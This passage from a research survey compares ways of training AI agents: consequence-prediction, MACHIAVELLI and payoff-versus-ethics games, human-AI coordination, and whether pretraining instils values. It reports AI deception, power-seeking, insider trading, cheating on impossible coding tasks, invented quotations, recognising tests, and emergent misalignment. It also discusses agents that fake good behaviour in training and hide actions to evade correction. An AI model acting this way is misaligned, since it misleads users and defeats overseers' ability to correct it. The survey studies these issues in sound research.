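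The same paper, from February 2026, proposes training the model to predict the consequences of its actions, without any demonstrations. The model takes an action in a text environment and predicts what it will observe next, such as what is on a table it walks to. The software rewards the model if the prediction is close in meaning to what it then observes, so nobody has to tell it whether it completed the task.

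This training raised a Qwen model's success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. In a customer-service test, it raised a newer Qwen model's success from 31.9% to 38.8%, about the same as training on task success (38.0%). Using the two kinds of training in turn gave 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% in customer service. The combination did at least as well as plain imitation, which scored 82.5% and 43.7%, without using any demonstrations.

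When the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning to predict the exact words of the next observation, its success on ALFWorld fell to 2.8%. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 77.3% to 67.2%, while the model trained with rewards for its predictions still scored 74.9%. This is what we would expect from Shenfeld and colleagues' account of forgetting.

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model corrects the student model's own attempts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that writes an answer and a teacher that computes next-token probabilities at every point in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This resembles DAgger, with a second language model in place of the human expert. A 500-token answer produces 500 corrections instead of one score, so the student should need far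 fewer rollouts than it would with rewards.

The saving depends on having a teacher that can already do the task, and training that teacher also required data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* proposes a way to reduce this requirement. It trains a small teacher with rewards, then passes on the change that training made in the teacher's behaviour to a student that can be larger and stronger. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) treats distillation as a form of reinforcement learning and reuses old attempts, which would save more rollouts.

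The counts below come from different models and tasks, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Feedback | Typical practice | Transfer to new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts (GEPA) | Scores and written comments | 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts | Prompts suit one task but can work with another model |
| Rewards (GRPO) | A score for each attempt | 24,000 to 138,000 rollouts | Often good, but can make the next task harder to learn |
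| Demonstrations (SFT) | Recorded answers or actions | No rollouts by the learner; 10,000 to 138,000 solutions in Hou and colleagues' tests | Poor with narrow data, as good as rewards with enough varied data |
| Early experience | Demonstrations and the results of alternative actions | Several extra actions per demonstrated step | Better than imitation at first, but little gain in a later test |
| Predicted consequences | What happens after each action | 3 to 6 rollouts per training task, before any reward training | Better than task rewards alone on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks when combined with them |
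| On-policy distillation | A teacher's probabilities for every token | Should be fewer rollouts than with rewards | Should be better than plain imitation, because the student trains on its own attempts |

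## Game experiments on harmful choices and human partners

Most of the experiments so far scored agents on whether they completed a task. We can learn little from those scores about two of the three senses of alignment: whether an agent avoids harming others when harm would benefit it, and whether people can predict it and work with it. Researchers can test both in games, because they can record every choice and nobody gets hurt.

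### Points and harm in text adventures

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks from a list of actions. The actions have hidden labels for harms such as deception, stealing and killing, and for power, which includes money and social influence.

Pan and colleagues compared a reinforcement learner trained to earn points with two agents built on GPT-4, one of which was also told to behave ethically. They found that agents trained to maximise reward tended to seek power and act unethically. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the 30 test games. They replaced GPT-4 with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to make the results easier to reproduce.

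Points in the table are percentages of the points available. For violations and power, 100 is the level of an agent that picks actions at random.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learner | **29.7** | 162 | 164 |
| Reinforcement learner with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Reinforcement learner, half steered by harm classifiers | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
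| Reinforcement learner, fully steered by harm classifiers | 11.9 | **95** | **88** |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The reinforcement learner earned more than twice as many points as Llama and committed 56% more violations. This is weak evidence that language models are better aligned by default, because Llama earned barely more points than an agent choosing at random and committed a similar number of violations. A model that mostly failed to follow the game would produce the same pattern without any moral restraint. Llama killed 19% less often than the random agent, but it deceived 7% more often and trespassed 11% more often. With only ten playthroughs per agent, some of these differences may be noise.

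The points comparison is also uneven, because the reinforcement learner had practised each game for 50,000 steps and Llama had not practised. Violations are counted over a whole playthrough, so an agent that lasts longer has more chances to commit them. Per point earned, the reinforcement learner committed about a third fewer violations than Llama.

The ethical prompt had a small and uneven effect. Llama stole less and did less non-physical harm with the prompt, but it deceived just as often and spied slightly more. A stronger model might follow such an instruction much better, but we can't tell from the rerun whether GPT-4 or any later model would. The effect of an added prompt is also not evidence of how well a model is aligned without one.

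Both kinds of agent used pretraining. The reinforcement learner used DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to read the games, so it had some access to what words like "kill" mean. It still learned to do harm because only points affected its training. An agent needs some reason to act on whatever moral knowledge pretraining supplies.

### What it costs to avoid harm

The artificial conscience, which Pan and colleagues designed, gives the reinforcement learner such a reason. During training, a language model predicts how harmful each action is, and the software lowers the value of the harmful ones:

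$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{harm}(s,a)>\gamma]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the future points from taking action $a$ in scene $s$. The bracket is 1 if the predicted harm exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. If robbing a merchant is worth 10 points and trading is worth 8, a penalty of 5 makes trading the better choice.

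In the rerun, the conscience removed about nine-tenths of the reinforcement learner's violations above the random level and lowered its score by only 7%. So most of the harm was unnecessary for a good score. The agent did it because the reward didn't discourage it, much as nothing discouraged the CoastRunners boat from ramming its rivals.

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted a method that works without retraining. They trained classifiers to recognise each kind of harm and mixed their preferences with those of the finished agent:

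$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

If the agent would rob the merchant 80% of the time and the classifier would allow it 10% of the time, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes the probability of robbery 45%. Each increase in $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 reduces both violations and points.

Half steering reduced violations to the level of random play but also lost the agent nearly half its points, so the conscience offered a much better trade-off for anyone able to retrain the agent. The classifiers' errors may partly explain the lost points. The classifiers were right about 89% of the time on average, but actions that involve killing are rare, with roughly 100 examples compared with almost 20,000 that don't involve it. At that error rate, a classifier would raise over 2,000 false alarms for about 90 correct warnings, and the agent would avoid many harmless moves.

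Steering against one harm can also increase another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is the alternative to violence in many scenes. When Mujtaba and colleagues instead steered the agent with a conscience towards harm, its deception and killing rose close to the levels of the agent without one.

### Learning what people consider wrong

A household robot that learned its owner's values by trial and error would have to do some bad things before learning that they were bad. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied how to reduce that harm. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each was from 0 to 100. The agent played a bandit game for up to 1,000 rounds. In each round it chose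 one of ten actions and received that action's human rating, plus a little noise, as its reward. An action rated below 50 counted as immoral.

Most of the learners used a kernel, a table of how similar each pair of actions is. They predict the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones:

$$\hat y=k_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ lists the ratings seen so far, $K$ holds the similarities among the actions already tried, and $k_*$ holds their similarities to the new action. Suppose the only action tried is stealing candy, with a rating of −3 on a scale from −3 to 3. If stealing a wallet has a similarity of 0.8 to it, the predicted rating is −2.4, and the learner can avoid that theft without trying it.

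In simulations, the learners took fewer immoral actions when their table was closer to the true similarities. When the table was wrong enough, they did worse than a standard method that used no similarities, as a learner with a bad prior does at the combination lock. With human ratings, tables that better matched people's sense of similarity also led to safer learning. But the advantage depended on the task. When the reward was the number of characters in the description, a human-like table was no longer the best.

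A later version of the study put nine language models in the same situation, including GPT-4o and several Llama models. The prompt listed earlier actions and their rewards, with an instruction to choose the action that would earn the most. The kernel-based learners took many more immoral actions while learning than the language models, most of which averaged less than one. The worst language model averaged 2.9.

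This is an advantage in safe learning, because a model that can already identify stealing as wrong doesn't have to steal to learn that. But the reward was the moral rating itself, so the most moral choice always earned the most. The experiment therefore tests whether the models can identify what people approve of, not whether they would give up anything to do it. Wynn and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to post-training on human preferences. Another 28 models refused to answer, so the result covers only the models that played.

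### When the moral choice pays less

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in games where acting ethically lowers a player's own payoff. In one scenario, the model plays the head of a technology company and decides each month whether to train its product on data that violates users' privacy. Suppose there are 100 new users. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one does, it gets 25 and its rival gets 75. If both violate privacy, a scandal reduces the total to 60, and each gets 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a company gains more users by violating privacy whatever its rival does, but both companies do better if neither violates it.

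The other game was a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of an endowment $E$ to put into a shared fund. The payoff of player $i$ is

$$p_i=E-c_i+\frac{a\,(c_1+\dots+c_N)}{N}$$

where $c_i$ is the player's contribution, $N$ is the number of players, and $a$ is a multiplier between 1 and $N$. With two players, an endowment of 100 and a multiplier of 1.5, each gets 150 if both contribute everything. If only one does, that player gets 75 and the free rider gets 175.

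Backmann and colleagues wrote a neutral version of each game and three moral versions, about privacy, pollution and honest reporting to a business partner. The models received no explicit goal and played against one opponent that always cooperated and another that never did. A payoff of 100 in the table means the model always took the most profitable action available, and 0 means it always took the least profitable.

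| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral versions | Payoff, moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | **76.3%** | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 49.3 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5 |
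| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | **91.5** |

Every model cooperated more when the choice had a moral meaning, although the payoffs still favoured selfishness. A reinforcement learner trained on these payoffs against the same opponents would learn never to cooperate, so all nine models did better than that. But the range from 8% to 76% is too wide to generalise about how language models behave by default. The three models that Backmann and colleagues class as reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3) averaged 23%, and the other six averaged 50%. The two groups differ in much more than their reasoning, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of reward training.

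The models behaved less morally under pressure, and all of them cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. Most behaved best when the harm would fall on a business partner and worst when it would fall on the users, who had no part in the game. This is worrying because an agent that works for a company will often affect people who are not in the conversation. For the two models tested with reworded prompts, scores changed by only about two percentage points.

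However, a low score can reflect retaliation rather than bad character. An agent that cooperates only with opponents who cooperate would score about 50%, because half of its opponents never cooperate. Claude's choices matched its opponent's previous move 76% of the time, so some of its apparent selfishness was probably retaliation. Many people would find that fair, at least towards a partner who had broken a contract. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not apply to models from late 2026.

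### Labelled harms in fictional worlds

Scores in all these games depend on which actions people labelled as harmful, so different labels could change which agent looks better. One of the MACHIAVELLI games in the rerun is *Undercover Agent*, in which the player presumably has to deceive people. MACHIAVELLI also counts earning money towards power, though few people would object to earning money.

The games also make harm easy to notice. In the privacy scenario, the prompt describes one option as violating privacy. A model that behaves well when told about the harm may miss it in real work, where it has to recognise for itself that a profitable step would hurt someone.

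A language model's conduct in an adventure game might be a poor guide to how it would treat a customer. People who would never steal are happy to play thieves, and the model may likewise be playing a role, since its training data includes many stories in which the hero lies and fights. The prompt used by Wynn and colleagues even stated that the actions involved no real people or places. This problem hardly arises for the reinforcement learner, which can only play the game it was trained on.

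A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. The prisoner's dilemma is in many textbooks, and MACHIAVELLI has been public since 2023. GPT-4o's cooperation rises from 20% to 68% when the story involves contracts, pollution and privacy. The model may be responding to the interests of those affected, or to a good guess about what the researchers want to see. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing is at stake. Only evidence from outside games, such as audits and incidents, can distinguish between these explanations.

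### Cooking with a stranger

Harmless agents can still be poor partners. An agent that expects perfect play loses nothing when its opponent in chess makes a mistake, but in a cooperative game the same expectation can lower the team's score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that picks a plan worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets only 1 point.

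They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate. Some kitchens are so narrow that the cooks collide, and others require them to pass ingredients across a counter. The researchers compared several ways to train a cook:

1. In self-play, the agent trains with a copy of itself.
2. In population-based training, it trains with a changing group of other agents.
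3. In behaviour cloning, it imitates recordings of people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen.
4. In the last method, the agent trains by PPO with the behaviour clone as its partner, so it learns to work with something that plays roughly like a person.

The self-play agents did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves, but they often did no better than the simple imitator when paired with a simulated human (a second clone, trained on different recordings). The agent that had practised with a clone did best with the simulated human.

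The same pattern appeared, less strongly, when 60 people each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored higher on average than those trained by self-play or population-based training. It had a clear lead in three kitchens and scored about the same as the better of the other two in the rest. The test did not include the plain imitator.

The self-play agents failed with human partners because they had learned conventions from playing with copies of themselves that people didn't know. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept moving either clockwise or anticlockwise and bumped into their partner until the person gave way.

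Sixteen human recordings were too few to produce an excellent player, but they were enough to help reinforcement learning produce a better partner. Carroll and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that the clone's erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. They think this is unlikely because population-based training should have had the same benefit and did not.

The gap was smaller with real people because they adapted to the agent, which the simulated humans could not do. Simulated partners have other faults. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares clones with recordings of people and finds that the clones don't cover the full range of human behaviour. Researchers still rely on simulated partners. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores with simulated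 humans in the same five kitchens.

Even in tests with people, a high team score does not necessarily show that an agent can cooperate, because the agent may be able to do most of the task alone. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the cooking by itself, and the team's results did not change as people gradually took over more of the deliveries.

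### Human-like play in chess and Diplomacy

In chess, researchers can measure more exactly how predictable an agent is to people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how often chess programs choose the move a person played in the same position. Stockfish, a traditional search program, matched the person's move at most 41% of the time. Leela, which learned by self-play, reached 46%.

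They then trained a network with Leela's design on human games instead of self-play and called it Maia. Nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength, reached 51% to 53% accuracy. Each version was most accurate for players close to the level it had trained on, so an engineer can choose one to match a beginner or a strong amateur.

Weakening a strong chess program doesn't make it play like a weaker person. Stockfish with a shallow search plays worse, but its mistakes differ from those of a weak player. A partly trained version of Leela matched human moves no more than 26% of the time. Planning ahead also lowered Maia's accuracy at matching human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

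Imitation learning did not need fewer games than reinforcement learning here. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 12 million games are also enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman strength. The same number of games can produce an agent that beats people or one that plays like them, depending on where the games come from.

A good partner should be both understandable and strong. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a way to combine the two. The program looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

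$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)]-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where $u(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$, $\tau$ is an imitator's prediction of what people would do, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with natural logarithms. A large $\lambda$ keeps the program close to human play. Suppose people choose the usual move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move is better by 0.1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the program plays it 23% of the time. With $\lambda=0.001$, it practically always does.

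The researchers tried this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and need each other's support to advance. In a version without conversation, the program with $\lambda=0.1$ predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored much higher. The result mattered because self-play alone had produced a superhuman player for two-person Diplomacy that did badly in games with several people, since its moves did not fit what human allies expect. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that self-play has the same weakness in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

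Full Diplomacy also requires private negotiation, and promises are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built an agent called Cicero for it. In each round of negotiation it works roughly like this:

1. An imitation model predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner trained by self-play, with a penalty for straying from human behaviour, chooses Cicero's moves and a helpful move for its partner.
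3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on internet text and then on human Diplomacy games, writes a message that fits this plan.
4. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would be bad strategy.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

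Experts judged 62% of the language model's messages consistent with the state of the game when it was given neither the board nor the plan, and 87% when it was given both. Cicero therefore needed reinforcement learning for strategy as well as pretraining and imitation learning for conversation.

Cicero's success with people also doesn't prove that it was trustworthy. It based its messages on the moves it planned to make that turn, which made it more honest than the game requires. But it revised its plan after every message, so it could promise support it planned to give and later withdraw it, hurting an ally who had understood the message correctly.

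### Choosing one human behaviour among many

The jump-pad experiment in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* also measured how much work it takes to narrow an imitation-trained agent's behaviour to what a designer wants. The researchers used *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for consoles, and trained the agent in the same stages as a chatbot, with gameplay instead of text.

A network trained on 9,875 hours of human play reached one of the three jump pads in 56% of attempts, while random play never did. Further training on 300 good recordings raised this to 89%. A network trained on those 300 recordings alone reached a pad about 80% of the time and recovered less well after drifting off course, so training on general gameplay first helped even on this simple task.

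To teach the agent which pad to prefer, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs of attempts, with the better attempt in each pair labeled. About 100 pairs were enough for the model to rank new attempts correctly over 90% of the time. They estimate that a person could label that many in under an hour, though in the experiment a simple rule supplied the labels. The agent then trained on this reward with reinforcement learning for about a day of play and learned to go reliably to the left pad.

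The right pad was much harder to reach, and the agent got there only about 40% of the time after the same training. The 300 recordings had not prepared the agent to reach it from the starting points on the right-hand side. Only 1% of the attempts that ended at the right pad began at those points, so the agent almost never earned a reward from them. This is the coverage problem from the theory of reward training. Training first on the best fifth of the agent's own attempts solved it.

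Preferences can therefore correct an imitator efficiently if it can already produce the desired behaviour. But choosing between jump pads harms no one, and a human designer's judgements would be less consistent than the rule. The method also needs thousands of hours of human play, which a new game would not have.

### Language models as partners

Results from Overcooked, chess and Diplomacy suggest that an agent works better with people if it has learned from human behaviour. Language models have learned from more of it than any other agent, and they can explain their plans in words, so they could plausibly be good partners. However, text about cooking differs from recordings of two people moving around each other in a narrow Overcooked kitchen.

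*DuoCook* (2026) tested five models that can read images on a game like Overcooked, with 20 kitchens. The models completed between 7.5% and 35.0% of the orders, and the best two did better than a scripted player that had information the models lacked. Letting the models keep notes did not reliably help. However, the game paused while the model generated a response, and a single model controlled both cooks, so it never had to predict what a partner would do next. The self-play agents had failed at that task.

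*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) addresses that problem in a burrito-making version of the game. The prompt for one of its agents states that the teammate cannot communicate and instructs the model to infer the teammate's intentions from where they are standing, what they are holding and which equipment is nearby. People make these inferences without being asked. To find out whether a language model makes them well enough, researchers would have to pair it with people who had never played with it, as Carroll and colleagues did with their agents, and record who gives way in the corridor as well as how much soup the team serves.

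## Whether pretraining instils human values and reward training removes them

A language model is trained on many accounts of people lying, stealing, apologising and forgiving each other, so it can usually recognise a lie and explain why people object to it. That knowledge doesn't guarantee good conduct, since the reinforcement learner in the MACHIAVELLI games had some of it and still did harm. The case for default alignment is that a language-model agent also acts on what it learned from those accounts, though it may stop doing so once developers have trained it enough on rewards.

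### Goals written in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made an early version of the optimistic case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They based it on agents that store their goals as ordinary sentences and repeatedly call a language model to make and update plans. Such an agent behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, so people can predict it in much the same way as they predict each other.

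Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design helps with three problems. The first is reward misspecification, as in CoastRunners, where the points did not match what the designers wanted. A designer can tell a language-model agent to finish the race without ramming anyone. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but not new situations. For example, a robot whose charger always stood by a red door might learn to look for red doors. A written goal leaves the agent less to guess. The third is that a neural network's goals are hard to read from its weights, whereas a language-model agent's goal is written in sentences that people can read.

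This works only if the sentence really is the agent's goal. The language model's weights determine how it interprets the sentence and whether it acts on it, and they are as hard to read as any other network's. Developers now also train models on rewards for completing tasks, as the K2-Horizon team did, which could teach a model goals that aren't in any prompt.

In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) makes the more limited claim that language models have moral concepts, which no earlier AI system had. Moral behaviour in people also requires a sensible way of organising those concepts, the motivation to act on them, and enough self-control to do so. In an informal test, Lazar asked GPT-4 to imagine being a robot that sees a woman leaving a supermarket with several bags and reaching for a small child's hand. GPT-4's answer was to carry the bags, because holding the child's hand might make both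 the child and the mother uncomfortable. Developers can tell an agent with such concepts to pursue a task only if the downsides are reasonable and to ask when unsure, whereas it would be very hard to write a reward function for "reasonable".

But Lazar calls raw pretrained models "horrible" because they reproduce the hatred in their training data, and credits later training on human and AI feedback with making them fit for public use. The effects of that training are also brittle, since researchers have removed them from GPT-4 with a little more fine-tuning. Lazar leaves open whether the moral skill itself comes from pretraining or from the feedback.

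Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues in *Alignment will happen by default* that a model learns from text what is good and bad, and that later training quickly pushes it towards the good. As developers have trained models on more and more rewards, the models have become better at following their developers' intentions.

In one experiment, managers at a simulated trading firm stressed how badly they needed a profit, and the agent traded illegally on inside information. It almost never did this when the researchers strongly discouraged it in the prompt, and almost always did when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso infers that the agent had been guessing what its managers wanted. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on rewards from a lie detector, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

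Both results are better evidence that models are easy to correct than that they are aligned by default, because in each case the models' behaviour improved after someone added an instruction or a reward. One commenter on the essay noted that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when its prompt asked it to report such tasks instead. Another described a model that repeatedly invented quotations from a document it couldn't read. Other commenters thought the model was confused, not deceitful, which is plausible, but it still did not tell the user about the problem.

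The optimistic view has led some people to change their careers or forecasts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

### Why a good character might not last

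Steven Byrnes agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that today's language models get human-like motives from imitation. Pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to write "a" there. If people in its training text usually comfort a grieving friend, the model will tend to write something comforting too.

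A reinforcement learner that watches people learns only facts. In Byrnes's example, an observer sees Ahmed join a queue and leave with ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless it already wants some. An agent could likewise learn exactly what hurts people without caring whether it hurts them. Most people have innate social drives that make them care, but nobody knows how to write those drives as a reward function.

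Byrnes therefore treats a language model's kindness as real evidence about its motives, but expects an agent shaped mainly by rewards to be kind only when kindness serves its goals. In April 2025 he thought that language models still got their abilities overwhelmingly from pretraining, with a small but growing share from rewards, and he saw a correspondingly small but growing amount of callous behaviour. In another essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that developers write reward functions in code, not natural language. If rewards come to dominate training, the advantage of stating goals in words could disappear.

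Hubinger (2025) is also fairly happy with current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, he says he would find it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person. He and Garriga-Alonso largely agree about the models of 2025 but disagree about what further training will do.

In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and he has since lowered that to 1–5%. At the time, he also estimated a 10–15% chance that reward training would bring out a bad persona, one of the many characters a model can play because it has read about them. Such personas have been easy to catch so far because they write down their bad intentions. A more capable model might imitate a real superintelligence instead of a film villain,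 and would be better at hiding its intentions.

He had given the highest probability, 20–25%, to rewards for long tasks, such as running a company for years, and this remains his main concern. Money and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so training on these tasks rewards an agent for acquiring them. With enough such training, the agent might stop playing characters from its pretraining and develop lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals.

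Rewards could not correct such an agent, because it behaves perfectly to protect its bad goal and so earns the same reward as an agent with good goals. Hubinger thought that developers had not yet done enough training on long tasks for this problem to appear.

### Agents that learn mainly from experience

Some leading researchers want much more reward training. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation can make an agent competent but can't take it far beyond what people already know. Their example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on human work, then produced a hundred million more by reinforcement learning.

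Human ratings impose a similar limit, because a rater may not recognise an idea better than any they have seen. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would come from people who ate the cake, not from an expert who had only read the recipe. Other grounded rewards might come from exam results, heart rates or the strength of a new material.

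A single measurement is a poor statement of what someone wants, so they propose a reward that the user can steer:

1. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter.
2. A neural network combines relevant measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, into one reward.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the software adjusts the network.

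Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. As a formula, it is roughly

$$\max_{\phi}\;F(\pi_\phi)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\phi(x_t)\Big]$$

Here $R_\phi$ is the reward network with weights $\phi$, and $x_t$ is what the agent has observed of the user and the world at step $t$. The policy $\pi_\phi$ maximizes that reward, and $F$ is the user's satisfaction with the policy. The agent learns mostly from measurements, and a small amount of human feedback keeps the measurements tied to what the user wants.

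They see safety benefits in this. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. If a badly chosen reward led it to turn everything into paperclips, people could correct the reward before it used up the Earth's resources. But they accept that this doesn't guarantee safety. They also expect people to have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and more trouble understanding agents that don't reason in human terms.

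Byrnes replies that the fitness agent could earn more reward by forcing its user to exercise, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. At first, the user would complain and the software would correct the reward, much as OpenAI could have changed the points in CoastRunners. Byrnes expects such corrections to stop working once an agent can foresee them and plan around them, for example by hiding its actions. The user's satisfaction is also a score, which the agent could raise by deceiving the user.

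A pretrained language model might make a better reward network, since it would have learned that people don't buy step counters to attach to paint shakers. But the agent would still be training against that model's scores and could learn to exploit errors in them. The proposal relies on many small, reversible errors happening before any large one, and neither essay can establish whether they will. Experiments can test the more basic question of how much of a model's behaviour comes from each stage of its training.

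### What a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on a different set of about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a temptation and either resist it or give in.

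The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad action always offers some advantage, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 scenarios, and the researchers held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

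| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | **9%** | **6%** |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so ordinary pretraining had given this model hardly any preference for good conduct. That counts against the strong form of the default-alignment claim. However, the model is far smaller than today's leading ones, and every scenario is about an AI system. The web contains many frightening stories about AI, and removing them from the training data improved the model's choices. The model might have chosen better if the scenarios had been about a nurse or an accountant.

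The experiment is good evidence for a narrower premise, that a model acts partly as its training text leads it to expect an AI to act. But the improvement from 45% to 9% came from training on documents that other language models wrote specifically to show the kind of conduct the test scores as good. This is safety training moved to an earlier stage, and a model trained only on ordinary human writing would not get it.

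Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on demonstrations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good documents. Post-training and the prompt had lowered the ordinary model's rate by 11 points, and adding the good documents lowered the rate by another 25.

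This result doesn't mean that pretraining generally matters more than safety training. Little of the post-training data was about safety, and most of that covered toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power. The models also received no reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, so the experiment can't show whether such training removes what a model learned from text.

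The lasting effect of bad examples depended on when they appeared in training. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining chose fewer bad actions than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. If so, filtering out all such documents could be a mistake. But when the researchers added the bad documents late in training instead, in some cases the harm outlasted post-training. The good documents worked nearly as well when added only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text (15.2% bad actions after post-training, compared with 13.2% when added throughout). The good documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 points.

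Later work has had mixed results. OpenAI tested the idea in March 2026 in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (midtraining is the stage between pretraining and post-training). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the documents helped in tests that resembled them, but the effect often disappeared in more realistic situations or after the model was trained to reason. Anthropic reports better results from documents that describe the principles a model should follow. Models trained on these documents and then on examples of good conduct behaved better as agents than models trained on the examples alone, with either 1,250 or 80,000 examples.

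### Rewards for cheating

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of misconduct can also lead to many other kinds. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

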